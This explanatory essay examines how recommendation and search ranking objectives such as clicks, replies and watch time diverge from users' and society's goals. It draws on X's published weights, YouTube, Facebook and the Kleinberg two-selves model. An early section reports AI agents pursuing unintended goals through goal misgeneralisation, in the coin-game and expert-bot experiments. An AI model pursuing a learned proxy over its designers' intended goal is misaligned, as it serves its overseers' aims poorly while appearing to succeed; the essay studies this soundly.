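# Goal misspecification in recommendation and search ranking: why ranking objectives diverge from social goals, and what aligning them would take

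## Ranking systems and what it means to give them the wrong goal

A ranking system is software that orders items such as posts, videos, songs, products or web pages for a person. Search engines do this in response to a query, while recommenders, such as those that fill the Facebook feed and the YouTube homepage, do it without one. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts search engines as a less central kind of recommender because a query specifies at least part of what the user wants.

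Recommender systems exist partly because people cannot ask for some of the things they would find useful. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, give the example of news, since nobody can search for an event they have not heard of. The other reason is the number of items available. A large platform may hold billions, and a fast first pass cuts them down to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. The system then gives each remaining item a score and ranks the items by it. Somebody has to decide what the score should measure, and that decision sets the system's objective, which is the quantity engineers train or tune it to maximize.

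### Objectives, proxies and engagement

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes what a designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer writes down (the design specification) and what the finished system does (the revealed specification). In its example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug to a new place on time without breaking anything. The designer may write a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for slowness. The formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly.

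The usual proxy in ranking is engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, define it as a user's action on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. Stray and colleagues define it more narrowly, as behaviour in the normal course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else, which makes it a proxy by definition. Engagement is attractive because platforms collect many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than survey answers. But the data need careful interpretation. For example, if older people read more slowly, time spent on a page will overstate their satisfaction.

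A goal is misspecified when it leaves out or misstates what its designers, users or society want, so that pursuing it well gives bad results. Rudner and Toner use social media as their main real-world case. A model that maximises time on site learns to serve disinformation and extremist material to some users because they appear to find it highly engaging, even though the objective looks harmless. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that recommenders cause mass radicalisation is weak. Stray and colleagues found that most studies of the question used designs that could not have detected it.

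Rudner and Toner presume that the ideal specification in this case would be to maximise engagement without radicalising anybody. This is an odd ideal, because it is what a company would want, with one constraint added. A user might write a different one, and a public health official another. An objective is misspecified relative to a particular party's wishes, and ranking systems always affect several parties.

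### Bad predictions and badly learned goals

A feed can disappoint for reasons unrelated to its objective, the most obvious being poor prediction. Many platforms show a small sample of users an item-level survey, which asks about one post or video (for example, whether it was worth their time), and then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that such models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they account for roughly 4% of the variation. Showing people what they would call worth their time may be a fine objective, but a feed built on such a model would still make many wrong predictions.

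With clickbait, the model correctly predicts that a user will click on a misleading headline, but the objective is wrong because it rewards the click. More data and a better model help when predictions are poor, but with a misspecified objective they help the system find more headlines like this.

AI researchers also separate misspecification from goal misgeneralisation, in which the objective is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to match it during training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a program that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place at first, so the program learned to go there and kept doing so after the coin had moved. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that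 knew the order. When they swapped in a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles skilfully, but it followed the bot and accumulated penalties, even though the reward was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can also occur together, when designers state a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

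Misgeneralisation is probably the lesser worry for feeds. The usual ranking model predicts particular actions and a formula combines the predictions, so anyone inside the company can read what the system maximises. But feeds do resemble one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent rewarded for chopping trees cleared the whole forest because chopping faster had always brought more reward until then. A feed also changes the supply it draws on, because publishers and creators respond to what it promotes.

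### Four things "maximise" can mean

Critics say that platforms maximise engagement, and companies often deny it. They disagree partly because "maximise" can mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues sort objectives into four levels in a paper written after a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute.

| Level | What people use it for | Typical measures |
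|---|---|---|
| Value function | Scoring each item for each user | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |
| Launch | Deciding whether to release a change, usually after a test of one to two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Holdout | Judging a team's work over 6 to 12 months, against users who did not get the new features | Change in impressions, daily active users or quality |
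| Company-wide | Setting goals for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |

The value function is the formula that scores each item, usually as a weighted sum of predicted actions. An impression is one appearance of an item on a user's screen. A holdout group is a random set of users whom the company excludes from a change to measure its effect.

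The levels can conflict. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed whose value function included fewer quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is looking at it, for instance as spam or clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active overall. A team that looked only at short launch tests would have dropped quality scores that a company concerned with long-run use would have kept. The one-month result comes from internal documents. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a journalist's book and give no figure for it, so the direction of the reversal is better established than its size.

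The same ambiguity came up in a trial in February 2026, the first of three test cases over claims that Instagram and YouTube addict minors by design. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had told Congress that Instagram gave its staff no goals to increase time on the app. According to Fortune (2026), the plaintiff's lawyer showed him internal documents that seemed to contradict this, and Zuckerberg replied that the company used to have such goals but had deliberately moved to "utility". The Daily Journal reported that the lawyer also showed jurors later "milestones", which projected that daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's reading of them.

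Both men could have been right about the facts. A company can forecast that time spent will grow, and give predicted watch time a heavy weight in its value function, without setting any team a target for time spent. A statement about goals at one level is therefore weak evidence about the others, and outsiders rarely see the value function.

### Three gaps

Zuckerberg defended the move to utility with a "basic assumption" that if something is valuable, people will use it more. Economists use the term revealed preference for judging what people want from what they do. Some evidence supports the assumption. Platforms at the workshop reported that users with a chronological feed, one ordered by time of posting, spent substantially less time on the service and came back less often, and that the difference lasted for months or years. People who keep returning to a service presumably get something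 from it. But the normal feeds in these comparisons used much besides predicted engagement, so engagement ranking can't account for the whole difference.

The assumption can fail in more than one place, however. The complaint that feeds have the wrong goal covers three different gaps.

One reason ranking objectives diverge from social goals is that what people do can differ from what they want on reflection. People click out of habit, because a headline misled them, or because nothing better was on the screen, and the log records the same click each time. Stray and colleagues list cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations among the reasons behaviour is an unreliable guide to preference.

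Another gap lies between what users want and what is good for other people. Someone might enjoy a stream of false rumours about a local minority and still say, after a week's thought, that it was time well spent. The rumours suit both the user's behaviour and their considered judgement, but still harm the minority. False claims about vaccines are a less clear-cut case. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that misinformation lowered COVID-19 vaccination rates and so helped the virus to spread, presumably including to people who had never seen the posts. They add that nobody had directly studied how much personalised recommendation contributed.

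The company's own interest can also differ from what users want and from what is good for everyone else. Engagement is related to that interest but isn't the same thing. A subscription service depends on retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Services funded by advertising often choose content with one system and adverts with another, each with its own objective. Some operators, such as public broadcasters, don't aim to profit from ranking. And the Facebook users with fewer quality scores engaged more for a month but less in the long run, which was presumably bad for both them and Facebook. Platforms have other reasons to care about quality, and Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and ethics.

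The remedy depends on which gap a critic has in mind. Better measurement can bring a feed closer to what its users want on reflection, but by itself it doesn't help people harmed by a popular rumour. It also won't change the behaviour of a company that already knows what its users would prefer but makes more money by showing them something else. The problem then is the company's incentives, since the objective may be specified perfectly well from its point of view.

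### The recommender alignment problem

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe these problems in terms of AI alignment. The value alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour fit the values of its principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. In what they call the "recommender alignment problem", recommendations have to fit the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole.

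The paper does not separately define alignment with users, designers and society, but its examples give a fair idea of each. Alignment with users means more than giving them what they click on. Many people report watching more television than they endorse afterwards, so the paper suggests showing users a summary of their past month and asking how well it matches their goals. Designers have their own purposes. Spotify, for example, needs lesser-known artists to find listeners, because otherwise those artists will leave the service. Society includes people who never open the app, such as the residents of a quiet street that navigation software has filled with traffic.

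Stray and colleagues describe clickbait as one of the earliest recognised examples of misalignment. Early recommenders often maximised clicks, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. Yahoo and Facebook responded by factoring in how long users stayed on a page before coming back. Such hand-designed measures caught only part of the problem, and most large systems then trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. In most such repairs, according to Stray and colleagues, designers notice and name a bad outcome, build a way to detect it, and adjust the ranking to produce less of it.

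They criticize this routine for always being late. Months or years can pass before a problem is fixed, and the problems that get attention are the ones that designers and their social circles happen to notice. A fix may also introduce a worse problem that is harder to measure. For example, they suggest that optimizing for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

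Concepts from AI alignment are useful here, but the standard alignment problem assumes a single principal, whose goals the system should serve. A recommender has millions of users, plus a company and a public, and they disagree about what it should do. Stray and colleagues say explicitly that they are not trying to settle which values should come first, and people also disagree about who should decide.

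### Which social goals?

A social goal is an outcome that people want for people in general, including those who never used the item. There is no agreed list of social goals, but the most common candidates are well-being, accurate beliefs, low hostility between groups, and fair exposure for those who make the content. The 2023 synthesis by Stray and colleagues lists about thirty values, including privacy, tradition and environmental sustainability. They merged four earlier compilations and took the result to a workshop of about 40 people, nearly all of whom lived in the United States. Of the 29 who gave an affiliation, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. The organisers expected that bias and added ethical traditions from elsewhere, but a workshop in Lagos or Jakarta might well have produced a different list.

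People who agree on a goal such as fairness or well-being still have to decide how to define and measure it. Fairness on a music service could mean many things; Spotify has called a playlist fair if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. Facebook's proxy for well-being in 2017 and 2018 was "meaningful social interactions". People could reasonably object to either choice. The goals also conflict with one another, as free expression does with safety. A feed tuned for low hostility might bury angry posts about a real injustice.

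Researchers agree more readily on what is wrong with the present measures than on what should replace them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who include a researcher at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, write in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (2025) that accuracy, clicks and engagement no longer capture what matters to people. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) argues that staying with engagement is not a neutral choice, because ranking by engagement favours posts that excite, surprise or provoke, and so already promotes particular values, chiefly short-term and individual ones such as enjoyment and novelty.

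## How a feed turns clicks and watch time into a ranking score

If ranking by engagement promotes particular values, most of them enter the system through a short formula near the end of a long process. X (formerly Twitter) offers the clearest view of how this works. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that no other major social network has published elements of its recommendation algorithm. Twitter first released code in March 2023. In January 2026 X published the code of a newer system, which fills its "For You" feed, and it has added to that release several times since.

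### One request, from start to finish

When a user opens the For You feed, X's software looks up the accounts they follow and what they recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in the notes to its May code. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches posts by everybody else. To do this, one neural network turns the user and their history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer used AI to help trace the August code, puts the resulting pool at a few thousand posts.

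Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts they have already seen, and posts that come from accounts they have blocked or contain words they have muted.

For each remaining post, Phoenix estimates the probability that the user will take each action on a fixed list, such as liking or replying. The part of Phoenix that does this is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model built by Elon Musk's company xAI. X designed it so that a post's probabilities don't depend on the other posts in the batch. The software can therefore store scores for three minutes and reuse them if the user refreshes the page.

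The software combines the probabilities into one score per post and then adjusts it. In the August settings, when one author has several posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on towards a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. A later step reorders posts so that adjacent ones are less alike. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes this as deliberately giving up some score for variety. The software selects 50 posts, drops any that fail a safety check, and shows 35, with adverts placed among them.

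Finally, a feed of this kind records what the user did. A post that the user liked but did not reply to becomes a training example with a "yes" for liking and a "no" for replying, and engineers retrain the model on many such examples. The feed has no reactions to record for posts it never showed, so the model learns most about the sort of post it already ranks highly. X partly offsets this with software that can lift one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in the feed, which lets the system collect reactions it would otherwise lack.

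### The formula

The score itself takes one line:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The Σ means that the software calculates this product for every action on its list and adds up the results. The probabilities differ for each user and post, but the weights are usually the same for everyone, and people at the company choose them.

Suppose a feed predicts only three actions, and assigns a weight of 1 to a like, 10 to a reply and −20 to a tap on "not interested". These weights are invented.

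| | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Suppose post A is a photograph of a friend's dog and post B is a provocative remark about politics. Fewer people would like post B, and more would dismiss it, but three times as many would reply to it. With a reply weight of 10, post A scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 − 20 × 0.001 = 0.18 (the terms are for likes, replies and dismissals), and post B ranks above it. The posts tie at 0.14 when the reply weight is 6, and post A ranks first at lower weights, such as 2.

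The order differs between the two columns because someone changed how much a reply counts relative to a like. The model's predictions are the same in both. Choosing those weights is a value judgement, which more accurate predictions would not settle.

X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and now relies entirely on the transformer. That claim concerns how the system predicts behaviour. The weights that turn those predictions into a ranking score are still constants in a configuration file.

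### What the published weights show

The list of actions has grown, and people count it differently. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, found 18 probabilities and one continuous measure in the January code. X's May notes list 15 actions, including replying, reposting, stopping to read, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting, but nisalrenuja (2026) counted 22 in the May code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted about sixty in August, when X released far more of its system.

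For most of the year, outsiders could see the formula but not its weights. X explained in its notes that blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, but it gave no values in its January or May release, so outsiders could not work out whether a post like A or a post like B would rank higher. X published the weights on August 13, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, a repost of a TechCrunch report.

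Twitter had published an earlier set of weights in 2023, so the two sets can be compared. The 2023 numbers below come from Social Media Today's *X (formerly Twitter) open source algorithm ranking factors* and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, and the newer ones come from Antipov.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
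| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Sharing by copying the link | none | 20 |
| "Not interested", mute or block | −74 (one combined term) | −43.2, −58.8 and −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In Twitter's ranking formula, a reply counted as much as 27 likes in 2023 and 10 in August 2026. The 2023 formula gave its largest positive weight, 75, to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Both versions gave heavy negative weights to signs of dislike. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the negative weights because they let users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want, though it would have preferred clearer controls.

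The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it already has. X added a comment to the code to explain this after the August release, when a claim spread that one report cancels out 468 likes because the weights are 234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. X made the correction the next day, and also explained that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.01 to its score. A typical chance of reporting would then be below 0.002%, which takes off less than 0.005. For an average post, the possibility of a report therefore lowers the score by less than half of what the possibility of a like adds.

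Only the ratios between weights affect the order, because doubling every weight doubles every score. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December 2026 thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of AI, reports that the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. Over the same period the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" penalty shrank from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Mick nevertheless concludes from the change in the "not interested" weight that it now lowers a post's score more.

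The reply weight has probably caused the most trouble. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirming that the algorithm once favoured replies. Bier wrote that the reply predictor contributed most to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts written to make them angry, and that the company knew angry replies were bringing users more of it. Like post B, a post that makes someone furious can be very likely to get a reply.

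X responded by changing how much different replies count. Bier described a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts. Going by the code, this seems to mean adding 15 to the weight. If the user and the author follow each other, the author's original posts get a reply weight of 20 instead of 5, a fourfold increase. This favours conversation among friends over arguments with strangers, but a likely reply still added ten times as much to the score of a stranger's post as an equally likely like. Mick reports that X now also labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of these posts. One switch is missing from the public code, so nobody outside X can confirm that the rule is in force.

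Outsiders cannot check that X's servers run any of the code it publishes, and X supplies synthetic data for experiments instead of its users' records. Even so, the weights show what the company has chosen to reward, which critics of other platforms can only guess.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

A company can also change the quantity that its model predicts. YouTube's recommendations used to favour videos that people were likely to click on, but in March 2012 the company rebuilt them around watch time, and it did the same for search results that autumn. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, later explained in a company blog post, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), that a click does not show that somebody watched a video, let alone that it was what they were looking for. According to Goodrow, the change caused an immediate 20% drop in views, but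 YouTube kept it.

A video with a misleading title might get clicks from 10% of the viewers who see it but hold them for only half a minute, for an average of 0.05 minutes of watch time each time YouTube shows it. An honestly titled video might get clicks from only 4% of viewers but hold them for five minutes, for an average of 0.2 minutes. Ranking by clicks would put the misleading video well ahead, while ranking by watch time would put the honest one ahead by a factor of four.

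*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, a 2016 Google paper by Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes a way to predict this average. An ordinary click model learns from a record of which videos users did and did not click, and counts every click equally. The paper's model learns from the same record but weights each click by how long the user then watched, and gives each non-click a weight of one. The odds it learns are the total time watched divided by the number of showings without a click. Suppose YouTube shows the honest video 1,000 times. Forty people watch for five minutes each and 960 don't click, so the odds are 200 divided by 960, or about 0.21. This is close to the true average of 0.2 because most showings get no click.

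YouTube also made watch time, the quantity in its ranking score, a growth goal for the whole company. In John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), Goodrow recounts that YouTube aimed to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016 and did so that October.

The 2012 switch from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time was arguably an improvement. YouTube accepted fewer views to stop rewarding misleading titles, which would have been hard for a company interested only in its headline numbers. But watch time is still a measure of engagement, and the new objective gave creators a reason to make longer videos.

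### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would aim to help people have more "meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family. The company cited research that linked talking to people online with greater well-being and passive scrolling with lower well-being. Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time users spent on Facebook. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in September 2021 suggest another motive. Comments and original posts had declined during 2017, and staff worried about the consequences.

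According to the same documents, a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text for 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare for 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points according to how closely the two people were connected. Facebook also used the scale to measure whether the change was working, so it affected both how posts were ranked and how the teams that ranked them were judged.

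The score measured how "meaningful" an interaction was by which button someone pressed and how much they typed. A long comment therefore scored well whether it came from a cousin writing about a new baby or from someone calling the cousin an idiot.

Within about a year, Facebook's own researchers found that the new approach was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they posted. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have other reasons to attack each other. The accounts are therefore evidence of what people who study the feed for a living believed it rewarded, not of how much the feed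 changed.

Staff proposed fixes, including removing a component that boosted posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook removed it for health content and for civic content, which covers politics and social issues. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change widely if it would materially reduce meaningful social interaction, the metric Facebook had introduced two years earlier to make people better off. Facebook told the *Journal* that people will find some ways to exploit any optimization, and that it has staff who work on those.

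Facebook's angry-face reaction is a cleaner test. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had found posts with many angry reactions disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not measurably fall, so at least in this case Facebook had not needed the extra weight to keep users active.

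In August 2021 Facebook announced that it would put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. It later removed the comment and share weights for civic content. By then it had accepted that a comment under a wedding photograph means something different from a comment under a news story, a difference that a single set of weights cannot express. Meta's *Ranking and content* now describes the feed's goal as showing people posts they find valuable, which is broad enough to fit almost any set of weights.

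### How companies choose the weights

According to Twitter's notes to its 2023 code, staff first set the weights so that each action contributed a nearly equal amount to the average score, which by itself gives rare actions large weights. They then adjusted the weights from time to time to improve the company's metrics. At YouTube, Zhao, Hong and colleagues similarly predicted several kinds of engagement and satisfaction, combined the predictions in a weighted formula, and tuned the weights by hand (*Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, 2019).

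Companies usually adjust the weights by running launch tests for a week or two, comparing, say, a higher weight on replies with the current one. Clicks and time spent respond quickly, but the company mostly wants to know whether people will still be using the service in a year, which is much harder to measure.

Part of the difficulty is noise. Suppose the average user opens an app on 5 days out of 14, and that the standard deviation, a measure of how much users differ, is also 5 days. A new set of weights raises the average by 0.1%, or 0.005 days, a gain worth having for a service with a billion users. A common rule of thumb is that each group in the test needs 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² users, which here is 16 million. Analysts can reduce this number by adjusting for how active each person was before the test. If the correlation between earlier and later activity is 0.9, about 3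 million users are enough. Only the largest platforms can spare that many people for one experiment, and they have hundreds of other changes to test.

The number of weights makes this worse, since 20 weights with only two candidate values each give over a million combinations. Companies therefore use statistical methods to predict which settings are worth trying next. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2019) tested one of these methods on a ranking system at Facebook in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*. Such methods reduce the number of experiments needed, but people still have to choose which outcome to improve and which losses to tolerate.

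A short test also doesn't reveal everything that will happen after a launch. Users may react to a feed because it is new. Creators won't change what they make because of a test on 1% of their audience, but they may well when the weights change for everyone. The test and control groups also affect each other, because a user whose feed encourages replies will reply to people whose feed does not.

Because retention takes a long time to measure, companies forecast it from short-term measures that correlated with it in past experiments. These forecasts are less reliable when the new change differs from those tested before. A forecast based on the first month of Facebook's experiment with fewer quality scores would have been in the wrong direction.

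A company therefore has more freedom in choosing weights than the word "optimization" suggests. If an experiment can't distinguish between two sets of weights by their effect on retention, the company can pick the set it thinks is better for people without a detectable loss of retention. The weight on the angry-face reaction looks like such a case. For the same reason, a platform may keep a harmful weight for years without good evidence that it makes money.

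### Whether engagement ranking makes people use a service more

The platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that ranking a feed increases how much people use it. Twitter kept a small, randomly chosen group of users on a chronological timeline for years after it introduced ranking in 2016. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2022) used records from November 2021 and found that this group had about 38% fewer impressions a day than users with the ranked timeline. Because the group was chosen at random and kept for years, neither differences between users nor the novelty of the change can easily explain the gap. Meta's experiments during the 2020 US election also found that people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram.

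Twitter's ranked timeline also included posts from accounts the user did not follow, so some of the 38% may come from the larger supply of posts.

A smaller experiment at Facebook gave a less clear result. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported in 2021, from internal documents, that the company had switched off ranking for about 0.05% of users in early 2018. They hid 50% more posts and had fewer meaningful social interactions, which suggests that they liked the feed less. But they also spent longer scrolling, looking for something interesting, and Facebook earned more from the adverts they scrolled past, so more use can be a sign, at least for a while, that a feed is working badly.

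Bandy and Lazovich focused on insults and other abusive posts that fell just short of breaking Twitter's rules. Such posts made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one. That counts against the idea that ranking by engagement must fill a feed with abuse, at least with the weights and safeguards Twitter had in 2021. But people with the ranked timeline saw so many more posts overall that they still saw more abusive ones.

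## Why what people click differs from what they want

When companies treat heavier use of a feed as evidence that it serves people well, they rely on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Economists have tended to trust people's choices more than their answers to questions, because the answers may not predict what they do later. Ranking systems apply this assumption to very small choices. A model trained on clicks treats every click as evidence that the person wants more of the same.

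*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

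Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform can make its users worse off even if its only goal is to make them happy, because it can see what they do but not how much they benefit. Critics often blame the failings of feeds on advertising, which gives companies a reason to want more of people's time, but this problem can arise without that incentive.

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues split the user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self thinks ahead about whether to stay. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. The reflective self gets to decide only when an item has no such appeal. Four quantities describe the user's situation:

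- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. A high *q* means that interest lasts.
- *p* is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self want one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.

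A visit has two parts. During the first, the reflective self is interested. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as each item sets off the urge to see another. This second part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gets nothing from these items and gives up W for each of them. Adding the two parts together gives:

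expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It predicts how the visit will go and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so an item is worth twice as much as the alternative and interest lasts five items on average. The table shows what happens as the pull of one more item grows.

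| p | Expected utility | Expected session length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 9 |
| 5/6 | 0 | 10 |
| Above 5/6 | The user quits | 0 |

At p = 0.8, the user sees four more items on average after losing interest, and these use up four of the five units of benefit from the rest of the visit. Engineers who raised p gradually would see sessions double in length and then, with no warning in the session data, drop to nothing as the user went "cold turkey". When a platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. The model offers one explanation for why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

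### Why longer sessions are ambiguous

Now suppose the platform leaves p at zero and finds content that holds people's interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.8 to 8/9. Sessions again average nine items, but expected utility is 9 instead of 1. An engineer who sees sessions grow from five items to nine cannot tell which of the two changes caused it. A larger experiment would not help, because it would only measure session length more precisely.

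A video can be both hard to resist and worth watching. Suppose items with a stronger pull are also more valuable, so that v = 2 + p, and the other numbers stay the same.

| p | Expected utility | Expected session length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 14 |

Engagement and welfare rise together here until p reaches about 0.55. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer while users get less and less from them. A company that had seen engagement and satisfaction improve together for years could easily fail to notice that they had begun to diverge.

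Longer sessions can also be bad for users who feel no compulsion to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If v falls from 2 to 1.3 while q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and p stays at zero, sessions double from five items to ten and utility falls from 5 to 3. They prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it either has more pull or holds their interest longer while giving them less per item.

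They also show that if no content has much pull and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximises engagement will give its users close to the best result available. So the same objective could work tolerably well for science videos and badly for celebrity gossip on the same app.

Platforms have data besides session length. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, that suggests the content has become more compulsive, so companies have reason to watch retention as well as time spent. But retention is a late signal, because the user in the first example would keep visiting until almost all the benefit had gone. Real people differ in how much they value their time, so some would leave earlier. Reminders to take a break also provide evidence, because they give the reflective self a chance to decide. If many people leave as soon as a reminder appears, they were probably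 not staying by choice.

Whether clicks or watch time better reflects what a person wants depends on whether the reflective or impulsive self controls each behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assumes that the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decides for how long. If so, clicks are the better measure. YouTube made the opposite choice when it switched from clicks to watch time to stop rewarding misleading titles. Both views are plausible, and a platform may well need different measures for different kinds of content.

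### Twitter's ranking and what its users asked for

The model shows how behaviour and considered preferences could differ, but not whether they do on a real feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed.

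Participants then judged each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. They reported which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also reported how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Each person could take part up to four times, and together they took part 1,730 times.

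The effects below are differences between the ranked and chronological timelines, measured in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What participants judged | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
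| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked timeline expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Most of the anger was therefore already in tweets from people the participants had chosen to follow, and the ranking added to it.

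The ranked tweets left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This contradicted one of the predictions Milli and colleagues had written down in advance. They had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since companies select ranking systems partly for bringing people back.

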